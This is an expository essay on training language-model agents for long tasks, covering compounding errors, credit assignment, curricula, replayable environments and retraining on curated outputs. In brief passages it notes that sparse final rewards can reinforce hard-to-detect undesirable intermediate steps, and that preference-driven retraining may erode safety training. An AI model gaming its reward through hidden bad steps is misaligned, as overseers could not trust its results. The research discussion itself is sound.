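An agent that books a trip or repairs a program makes dozens of decisions in a row, and one bad decision can ruin the result. In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. For 100 steps, that chance is about 37% if each step is 99% reliable and about 90% if each is 99.9% reliable.

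Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, this gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a short test, makes the feasible task ten times as long. If this model were right, developers could train language models only on short tasks and they would become good at long ones too.

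### Why steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and in every turn it receives one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the best one, a 32B Qwen3 model, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have completed all 15 turns correctly 86% of the time.

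To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues changed the model's earlier answers in the conversation. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, which means a model's own mistakes make new ones more likely. This second effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5, the best of those tested in 2025, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

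A task's length can affect accuracy even on its first steps. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models the same calculation at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the shared ones. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

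Agents can also do better than $p^t$ because they sometimes notice and repair errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. An agent makes a mistake in 3% of steps, and an unrepaired mistake has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. The agent has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps if it never repairs anything, and about a 60% chance if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing the mistake.

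Real agents often miss the opportunity to correct a mistake. The same study used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A sample of failures can't show how often agents repair mistakes and go on to succeed. But it does point to a skill, reversing an earlier decision, that a model can't practise on one-step exercises.

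Researchers have also tried to infer the pattern of errors from how success declines with task length. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Ord later dropped this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk falls as the task proceeds.

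Zhao proves that such data can't establish this. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The agent will complete 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute ones. If every task carried the same constant risk, a 63% success rate at ten minutes would fall to 39% at twenty. The risk therefore appears to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. To tell whether risk falls within tasks or only differs between them, evaluators need repeated runs of the same tasks and results at fixed points during each run.

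### Spreading one score over many decisions

If skill at short steps does not simply add up to skill at long tasks, the obvious remedy is to train on long tasks, but this raises the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which decisions earned the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes a software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO gives all those tokens the same advantage, so when one bad tool call ruins an attempt, dozens of sensible calls are penalised too.

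Over enough rollouts these accidents average out, because a good decision turns up in successes more often than a bad one does, but the number of rollouts needed can be very large. Suppose an agent makes the right choice but has 50 steps left, each with a 90% chance of success. Only one rollout in 194 will then reach the reward, so the agent may need thousands of rollouts to learn that the choice helped. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) gives a general result: the number of samples needed to estimate an action's value grows exponentially with the remaining horizon, even though finding the action may take far fewer. The growth is much slower for a reliable agent. With a 99.9% chance of success per step, the agent completes the same 50 steps 95% of the time. Zhang therefore cautions that there is no universal multiplier for calculating the noise in the update from length alone.

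*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After GRPO training, a 1.5B model completed 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions that several rollouts had taken in identical situations had a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another. Between 39% and 47% of rollouts completed part of the task before failing, and they earned the same zero reward as rollouts that achieved nothing.

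BEACON, a training method, divides each rollout at milestones, such as picking up the right object. An action $j$ steps before a milestone earns a reward proportional to $0.95^j$. BEACON compares that reward only with those from rollouts that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Early actions that lead to a milestone therefore keep some credit even if the agent fails later. Success on the long tasks rose from 53.5% to 92.9%, close to the 96.8% on short ones, so most of the gap between short and long tasks came from poor credit assignment rather than a limit in the model. However, BEACON needs a program that recognises milestones, which a simulator can easily supply but an open-ended research project usually can't.

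### How much does partial credit help?

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, compared detailed and sparse rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The plan must meet the user's stated requirements and also commonsense ones, such as not taking two journeys at once. They used GRPO with three rewards:

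- The dense reward gave credit for the share of requirements met, with extra credit for meeting all of one kind and for a fully correct plan.
- The category-level reward dropped the credit for individual requirements.
- The sparse reward was 1 for a fully correct plan and 0 for anything else.

A fully correct plan earns the maximum under all three rewards, which differ only in how they score imperfect plans. The table gives the percentage of fully correct plans after 500 training steps, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

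| Reward | 8B model (%) | 32B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Category-level | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
| Sparse | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Dense, then category-level, then sparse | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

Before training, the 8B model never produced a correct plan. The sparse reward gave it almost nothing to learn from, since groups with no successes have zero advantages, and all five runs collapsed. The 32B model began with a success rate of 0.6%, which was apparently enough for the sparse reward to work about as well as the dense one. How much partial credit matters therefore depends on how often the model already succeeds. Moving from dense to sparse rewards during training did not significantly help either model.

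Zhu and colleagues use "dense" more narrowly than BEACON does. They give all rewards after the agent has written its plan, and each reward applies to the whole rollout. Their experiment shows the value of grading failures more finely, but it doesn't test whether to credit the agent for individual steps.

### Making long problems out of short ones

Long tasks with checkable answers are scarce, so Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (*H1*, 2025) built them by chaining problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Each problem in a chain uses the answer to the one before. In one example, Weng earns 10 dollars by babysitting. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the price and gets 45 dollars from her family, so she still needs 5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages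 a year. The model sees the whole chain at once, and the reward depends only on the last answer.

A 3B Qwen model solved 82.8% of single problems before this training. With independent errors it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to skills that single problems do not exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Their curriculum started with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps at each length. They compared it with three other schedules that used the same amount of compute:

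| Accuracy by number of problems in the chain (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems improved the model's performance on single problems but little else. Training only on the longest chains also failed, because the model almost never solved one. The curriculum worked because each stage prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains instead of 6.7%, so many more groups of rollouts contained a success. The gains are still modest in absolute terms. If errors were independent, 86% accuracy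 per problem would mean solving 47% of five-problem chains, nearly five times what the model achieved.

Motwani and colleagues also analysed mathematically how many rollouts training requires. In their model, an update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of rollouts times the chance that a rollout succeeds. If each step is 80% reliable, a 20-step chain succeeds about 1% of the time, and the batch needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length. With a curriculum, the batch grows only in proportion to the length. It still grows because a longer chain requires more reliable steps, so the failures that the model has yet to learn from become rarer. For the proof, they assume that each length has separate weights and that training on longer chains does not harm performance on shorter ones.

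The mixed schedule's result is suspicious because accuracy on two-problem chains fell to about a third of its starting value, even though the training data included such chains. This looks more like a faulty run than evidence against mixing lengths, and a similar experiment did not have this problem.

*R-HORIZON* (2025) ran that experiment, linking harder mathematics problems in much the same way. It first confirmed that stronger models also struggle with chains. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME but got all five answers right in only 24.6% of five-problem chains. If errors were independent, it would have done so in roughly 51%. Models often stopped early and left later problems unanswered. The researchers then used GRPO to train a 7B model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, in their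 original form and as chains of two problems (eight for MATH500).

| Training data | Single problems (%) | Chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.4 | 20.1 |
| Single problems | 74.3 | 21.3 |
| Pairs, reward for the last answer | 76.1 | 36.5 |
| Pairs, reward only if both answers are right | 75.9 | 40.2 |
| Chains of four, reward for the last answer | 73.7 | 43.2 |
| Lengths one to four mixed, reward for the last answer | 72.8 | 43.1 |

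Again, training on single problems barely improved performance on chains. Training on pairs helped with both single problems and chains, perhaps partly because each rollout contained two problems instead of one. Training on chains of four helped most with longer chains. The resulting model solved 50.6% of eight-problem MATH500 chains, twice the length it had trained on, compared with 8.4% for the model trained on single problems. Requiring both answers in a pair also helped. Some of that gain may come from a habit of reporting all the answers, since the test counts a chain as correct only if every answer is right.

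Agent tasks introduce new information partway through, an important feature that arithmetic chains lack. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) comes closer to agent tasks by testing multi-step workflows. A 1.7B model that completed every four-step workflow completed only 5 of 20 eight-step workflows and none of 20 sixteen-step workflows. Versions trained at those lengths completed 20 of 20 and 17 of 20, respectively. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so poor credit assignment can't explain the failure to transfer.

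### Training on one turn at a time

These results favour practice on long tasks, but a model can get that practice without long rollouts. In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated kitchen where an agent assembles burgers. A 70B Llama model acted as the expert, producing about 100 successful runs for each recipe. The researchers kept the runs with the fewest steps and split them into single decisions.

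A 1.5B model first learned to imitate these decisions through supervised fine-tuning. It then trained with GRPO on one decision at a time. Given the state of the kitchen, it proposed a group of possible actions, and an action earned most of the reward if it matched the expert's. Every rollout lasted one turn, so there was no later outcome to trace back to earlier choices. Hu and colleagues tested the result on full tasks in ten new kitchens, with three trials:

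| Recipe | Maximum steps | 70B expert (%) | 1.5B, imitation only (%) | 1.5B, imitation and GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 10 | 53 | 30 | 73 |
| Cheeseburger | 15 | 73 | 57 | 70 |
| Double cheeseburger | 23 | 20 | 13 | 30 |

The small model matched or beat its much larger teacher, although 30% on the longest recipe is still a low score. Training on shorter recipes did not teach models to complete longer ones. A model trained on burgers never completed a cheeseburger, and one trained on cheeseburgers never completed a double cheeseburger. However, the model trained on double cheeseburgers completed 50% of burgers and 37% of cheeseburgers.

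Single-turn updates therefore removed the need to assign credit over a long rollout, but training still had to include the situations that arise late in a long task, along with the right action for each. Here, supplying those actions required an expert that could already complete the task some of the time, so the method is hard to apply to tasks that no existing system can do.

Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound on success in the full task, but the bound is weak. Training can't lower the success rate by more than $4\delta$ per remaining turn, where $\delta$ limits how differently the model behaves in training situations and in similar new ones. Even if $\delta$ is only 0.01, the bound allows a drop of 92 percentage points over 23 turns. The experimental results are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

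### Are component skills enough?

Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in 2025 that commercial agents already owed their ability to do long tasks to training on shorter ones. His main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that generates millions of tokens to answer one query. OpenAI said it had trained the system on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same methods as for its o1 reasoning model. Lambert inferred that reinforcement learning made the model more robust at the individual parts of a task, while prompting and a longer running time let it combine them. But OpenAI's brief description is also consistent with training on complete research tasks.

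Lambert leaned towards pessimism about training on the final result of tasks that last hours or days. Difficult tasks usually take many attempts to learn, which is a problem when each attempt is slow. A sparse reward at the end of a very long rollout also makes it easier for training to reinforce undesirable intermediate steps that are hard to detect. But he acknowledged that many researchers had expected progress in mathematics to depend on rewards for each step of a solution, and that simple rewards for the final answer turned out to work better.

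Reports from 2026 support him only in part. *Tev* (2026) likewise describes public training collections for coding agents as large but made up of short tasks, with long tasks found only in small test sets. But developers have begun to train on longer tasks. *KLong* (2026) splits long trajectories into pieces for supervised fine-tuning, then runs reinforcement learning in stages with progressively longer time limits, much like h1's curriculum. *Tev* adds rewards for progress within a task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long-horizon agents, reports that the field is moving from sparse final rewards towards credit for individual steps. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of the two approaches, with reinforcement learning on long coding tasks and a later stage that combines the skills of several specialised models.

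A model can also learn the wrong habits from a length limit during training. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trained a 9B search agent with a limit of either 128,000 or 64,000 tokens. With the smaller limit, the share of attempts that ended in a valid answer fell from 99.9% to 67.0%. Some of this drop came from attempts being cut off, but the agent also began to write less and use its tools less often during training.

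Training on longer trajectories does not always produce a better agent, however. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on trajectories of different lengths, from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Those trained at the shortest length gave up too soon, and those trained at the longest often kept working after they had a solution and sometimes broke it. On one simple task, the model trained on 8,000-token trajectories succeeded in five of eight attempts. The 16,000-token model succeeded in three of eight and took almost twice as many steps. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference, but the 16,000-token model's successful runs were also longer on average across tasks.

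### Tasks that a model can replay

In the experiments above, the researchers could restart each task as often as they liked, which isn't possible for much real work. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that "grindability", the ability to run many parallel attempts in a simulator that behaves the same way each time, matters as much as having a checkable result. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and ask each to add the same feature, but can't send them all through the checkout on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why agents improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites and applications than at coding, even though both kinds of task have checkable results.

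Developers can build replicas of websites, and Patel expects this to get easier as AI gets better at writing them. He sees no such solution for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and no one can rerun a campaign with one decision changed.

Zhang's survey gives a technical reason why the ability to replay a situation matters. To measure the effect of one action, an experimenter would restore the exact situation before it, try an alternative and compare the results. Feeding the same text back to the model comes close to this for a written mathematics solution, but for an agent it doesn't restore the database, the web page or another person's state of mind. Zhang gives an example in which two opposite accounts of an action's effect fit the same record of text, actions and rewards perfectly, so collecting more records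 of that kind wouldn't show which is right. Besides providing more attempts, replay therefore makes it possible to learn why an attempt succeeded.

Developers put much of the effort in long-horizon training into making tasks repeatable, which fits Patel's account. The KAT-Coder report describes software that turns code repositories into reproducible environments, with tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The developers also vary the surrounding software so that the agent does not depend on one set of tools.

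It is harder to say whether skills learned on such tasks transfer to work that no one can repeat. Patel is doubtful, and cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse when they run with longer contexts than they trained on. Patel admits that this may be reading too much into the remark, which is about the amount of text, not the length of tasks. Motwani and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their arithmetic curriculum raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 5.1% to 10.5%, while training on single problems raised it to 6.9%. The curriculum also raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 22.9% to 47.1%, but accuracy on geometry puzzles fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. All of these tests have fixed answers and allow unlimited attempts, so they provide little evidence about business or politics. Patel's alternative is to train models on what happens when people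 use them. No one can repeat those attempts exactly, but millions of users provide similar ones.

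## Can a model improve by being deployed, curated and retrained?

Users of a released model routinely filter its outputs. A programmer keeps the code that works and deletes the rest, and someone who posts an AI-planned trip online is more likely to post a good plan than a bad one. If the developer then trains on what people kept, the next model learns from a filtered set of the previous model's outputs. This has already happened without anyone planning it. Corrêa and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web data gathered after GPT-3's release, when people were already sharing text they had generated with it. They simulated such a cycle to test whether it can improve a model's reasoning.

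### A simulated deployment loop

Corrêa and colleagues chose planning puzzles so that a program could check the solutions in place of users. Qwen3 4B, a small open model that reasons at length before answering, attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three domains. In Blocksworld, it had to rearrange stacks of up to ten blocks. In Rovers, it directed up to five robots that analyse rocks, take pictures and transmit the results. In Sokoban, it pushed up to seven boxes onto target squares in a maze, where a box pushed into a corner may be stuck permanently.

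Each generation went through the same cycle:

1. The model wrote one trace for every task, consisting of its reasoning and a final plan.
2. A validator checked the plans, and the researchers discarded every trace whose plan failed.
3. They pooled the valid traces with those of all earlier generations. If the pool held several traces for one task, they kept the one with the shortest plan and broke ties in favour of shorter reasoning.
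4. They fine-tuned the model on the pool, and the resulting generation attempted the same 1,000 tasks.

The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over three complete runs. Each domain had its own series of models.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 148.6 | 142.0 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 206.6 | 192.3 | 205.6 | 401% |
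| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 196% |

The percentage gains are large because the model solved so few tasks at first. Generation 5 still failed about four in five Rovers tasks and nine in ten Sokoban tasks. In Blocksworld and Rovers, nearly all of the gain came in the first three generations. Runs that continued to ten generations improved little after the fifth but did not get noticeably worse.

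The later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the starting model's plans had up to 20 steps, while generation 5 found many with up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often equally long, so the longer plans probably came from newly solved tasks rather than from wasteful solutions to old ones. The reasoning before the plan stayed about the same length, whereas reinforcement learning often makes it longer.

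Corrêa and colleagues also ran the loop without curation in Blocksworld. The number of solved tasks rose from 52 to 84 by generation 3, then fell to 79 by generation 5, compared with 154 with curation. Training generation 5 took 4,017 traces without curation and 356 with it. Judging by the number of tasks that earlier generations had solved, only about 370 of the 4,017 traces can have contained valid plans. Both versions therefore learned from a similar number of successes, but the uncurated one also learned from about ten failures for every success.

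Even so, the uncurated loop solved 27 more tasks than the starting model. Corrêa and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of the planning language's syntax and more reliable instruction-following. Some of the curated loop's gain of 102 tasks presumably comes from the same improvements.

### How much of the gain is new ability?

The researchers tested every generation on the tasks whose solutions it had trained on, which would normally make the scores hard to trust. Memorisation does not seem to explain much of the results, because generation 5 trained on one trace for each of 356 Blocksworld tasks but solved only 154 tasks in a typical run. But the experiment had no set of unseen tasks, so it can't show how well the skill carries over to new puzzles.

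The loop may also have made the model solve tasks more reliably without enabling it to solve new ones. The starting model solved about 52 Blocksworld tasks per run, but only 5 in all three runs. Most of its successes were therefore inconsistent, and it would have solved far more than 52 tasks with many attempts at each. Generation 5 solved 154 tasks per run and 38 in all three. Corrêa and colleagues do not report pass@k for large k, which would help show whether generation 5 could solve tasks that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts.

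*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports the same result for a similar loop. A 4B Qwen3 model received two examples of a text transformation and had to write a short program that also worked on other examples. An interpreter checked the programs exactly. In each round, Strozzi fine-tuned the model on its own correct programs, then tested it on two sets of 200 tasks that it never trained on.

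| Test set | Attempts per task | Starting model (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The retrained model did better with 8 attempts but worse with 64 in all four training runs. The gains also shrank from the first round to the second, from an average of 7.2 percentage points to 1.9 on the easier tasks with 8 attempts. Retraining on verified outputs made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of tasks it could solve, much as GRPO did in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

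This doesn't show whether the same narrowing occurs in Corrêa and colleagues' loop. Strozzi trained on each round's data alone, whereas Corrêa and colleagues kept every task's best trace indefinitely, so a solution the model found once stayed in the training data. That could slow the narrowing, but only a test with many attempts would show whether it does.

### Why keeping valid traces is reinforcement learning

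The experiment had no explicit reward but, as noted earlier, fine-tuning on valid traces moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a valid trace and 0 for an invalid one. Corrêa and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Suppose the model writes $N$ traces, of which $N_+$ are valid, and let $R_i$ be the reward for trace $i$. The REINFORCE estimate of the gradient is then

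$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Every invalid trace contributes zero, so only the valid ones remain in the sum. Supervised fine-tuning on those same traces minimises a loss, the average negative log-probability of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\ \text{valid}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Taking the gradient of the loss and comparing the two expressions gives

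$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

A step that lowers the loss therefore also raises the expected reward. The fine-tuning step points in the same direction as the REINFORCE step, but its length is the REINFORCE step's length divided by the fraction of traces that are valid. In Blocksworld, that fraction was 0.052 for the starting model, so at the same learning rate a fine-tuning step would be about 19 times as long. The longer step is useful when successes are rare, although optimisers that rescale their steps, including the one in this experiment, largely cancel the difference.

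The idea goes back at least to *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner") by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. They observed that discarding wrong answers approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1.

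Zelikman and colleagues also found that the loop stalls once the model stops solving new training problems, because it learns nothing from its failures. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had produced it without the hint. This usually isn't possible in a deployment loop, since people who share an AI's successes rarely supply the right answers to its failures. STaR is a deliberate training method, but Corrêa and colleagues asked whether the same improvement could happen unintentionally.

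### Where the equivalence stops

The proof above covers a single update on fresh traces from the current model. The experiment was more complicated, and each complication changes the reward that the loop in effect maximises.

Retraining on curated outputs doesn't penalize failures, whereas GRPO gives them negative weights. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the negative weights help by comparing GRPO with RAFT, which samples several answers per problem and fine-tunes on the correct ones. A 7B mathematics model averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks before training, 52.3% after RAFT and 56.3% after GRPO. RAFT reached 56.1% with the usual probability-ratio correction and clipping added. Most of its shortfall therefore came from slightly stale data rather than from ignoring failures.

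RAFT also improved faster for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its answers quickly lost variety and GRPO overtook it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same rapid loss of variety from training on successes alone, but also reports that training on failures alone damaged reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that REINFORCE did worse when it trained on problems where every answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues had seen pass@256 rise after training on such problems, so the value of these problems may depend on whether the aim is accuracy or coverage.

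Ignoring failures helps when the data are old. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that fine-tuning on successes is stable because a trace's probability can't exceed 1, so the objective has an upper limit. Penalising a failure has no such limit, because the logarithm of its probability can keep falling forever, and training that keeps pushing it down can break the model. A company working from months of stored logs may therefore do better to discard the failures.

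Corrêa and colleagues also extend their proof to a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ of the valid traces comes from an older model. Fine-tuning on this mixture is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward for each valid trace proportional to $1-\lambda+\lambda\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability that the older model would write the trace divided by the probability that the current model would.

If half the traces are old, a trace that the older model was four times as likely as the newer one to write gets a reward of 2.5, and one it was a quarter as likely to write gets 0.625. The ratio $\rho$ is the inverse of the usual correction for off-policy data, so it gives more weight to traces the older model favoured, instead of correcting for their overrepresentation. This may help prevent forgetting, which is one reason for pooling the traces, but the reward is no longer 0 or 1.

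For each generation, the researchers fine-tuned the original Qwen model on the latest pool instead of continuing from the previous generation's model. Generation 5 is therefore the original model after two passes over a better dataset, and only the dataset accumulates across generations.

The proofs don't cover the rule of keeping one trace per task. REINFORCE weights each task by how often the model solves it, so a task with an 80% success rate counts 40 times as much as one with a 2% success rate. With one trace each, they count equally, which shifts training towards the harder task. Choosing the shortest plan also rewards brevity. No fixed score for each trace could reproduce this rule, because whether a trace is kept depends on which others are in the pool. The rule seems to help, since keeping several traces per task or breaking ties at random gave worse results.

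### Why the loop did not collapse

Two of the researchers on the planning experiment, Ilia Shumailov and Yarin Gal, had earlier shown that training on a model's own output can make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

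*Model collapse* begins with the loss of rare outputs. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those outputs. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the phrase, in which case a model that fits its data exactly will never write it. Each generation loses a little more this way. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in simplified models, the process ends with every output the same.

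A validator brings outside information into that loop by distinguishing good outputs from bad ones, which nothing else in the loop does. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured the potential gain by training a small model to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix. The model's single best answer was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%. An outside check can therefore find good answers that the model produces but can't identify itself.

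The check needn't be perfect, but its errors matter most when the model usually fails. If users kept every valid plan and one in ten invalid ones, they would keep 52 good plans and 95 bad ones from the starting model's 1,000 Blocksworld traces. Feng and colleagues proved that, for classification into two categories with unlimited data, training succeeds completely if the filter keeps more correct examples than incorrect ones, and fails completely otherwise. Plans can be wrong in many ways, so the bad ones would not all teach the model the same mistake, and the threshold would be less sharp. Still, the planning experiment used an exact validator, which human users are unlikely to match.

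A model retrained on filtered output also picks up the filter's mistakes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear regression, repeated retraining moves the model towards whatever the filter treats as correct. If the filter is slightly wrong, early gains level off and may reverse. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degenerated, but with one they ended up about as clear as those from a generator trained on the full set of 60,000.

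A model can sometimes filter its own training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a 4B Qwen3 model checked its own answers and trained on those that passed, which raised its score on the 2026 AIME by 10 percentage points. On programming problems, training on unfiltered answers made it worse, while training on checked answers improved it. This is compatible with the eigenvalue result, where the model ranked its answers only by how probable they were, a much cruder test than reading an answer and looking for errors.

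In longer runs, filtering seems to help but doesn't guarantee stability. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a 3B Llama model improved over nine generations, though by smaller and smaller amounts. But *Spend Wisely* (2025) describes loops that improved and then deteriorated even though a reward model filtered the data. The decline occurred when each round used the same amount of data, and loops that increased the amount each round mostly avoided it. Corrêa and colleagues' data pool also grew each generation, which may have contributed to its stability.

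### When users choose by taste

A validator accepts any plan that works, but people also have preferences. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures and lets the user enlarge a favourite. A public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if developers repeatedly train on such choices.

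They assume that each output $x$ has an appeal $r(x)$, that users choose it with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and that the next model reproduces the chosen outputs exactly. If users choose from a large number of outputs, the probability of each one changes as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

After $t$ rounds, an output's probability is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. RLHF gives the same result if its penalty for departing from the starting model has strength $1/t$. Each round of choosing and retraining therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty, although no one has written down a reward.

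Small preferences compound quickly. If a model initially produces two styles equally often, and $e^{r}$ is 20% higher for one of them, that style is six times as common as the other after ten rounds and 95 times as common after 25. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in the long run only the outputs with the highest appeal remain. Outputs that tie for the highest appeal keep their original proportions, so a filter that accepts every valid plan equally would not reduce the variety of valid plans, apart from losses through chance, but the preference for the shortest plan would.

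Users' tastes may also change with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to a similar analysis and find that whichever output starts with an advantage eventually takes over. Mixing in enough data from another source removes the dependence on the starting point and produces a single stable outcome. These results come from idealised models, so they indicate the direction of change but not its speed in a real product. They do support Corrêa and colleagues' concern that the reward implicit in users' choices may conflict with the model's safety training.

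### Must lessons from use reach the weights?

A system can also learn from use by keeping more text in its context or by writing notes to a memory file. If these methods work well enough, developers may not need to put users' experience into the weights.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues for updating a model's weights with what it learns in deployment. The most instructive material becomes available only after release, when use reveals what people want from the model, how their organisations work and which mistakes it tends to make. Most of this information is lost when the session ends. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and argues that almost none of it currently improves the models.

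Keeping all that experience in context would take a lot of memory. Patel calculates that each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes in the 70B version of Llama 3, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. The weights store the equivalent of 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. This compression loses nearly all the detail, but Patel considers that an advantage because people get better at a job by absorbing its main lessons, not by memorising a transcript of every day.

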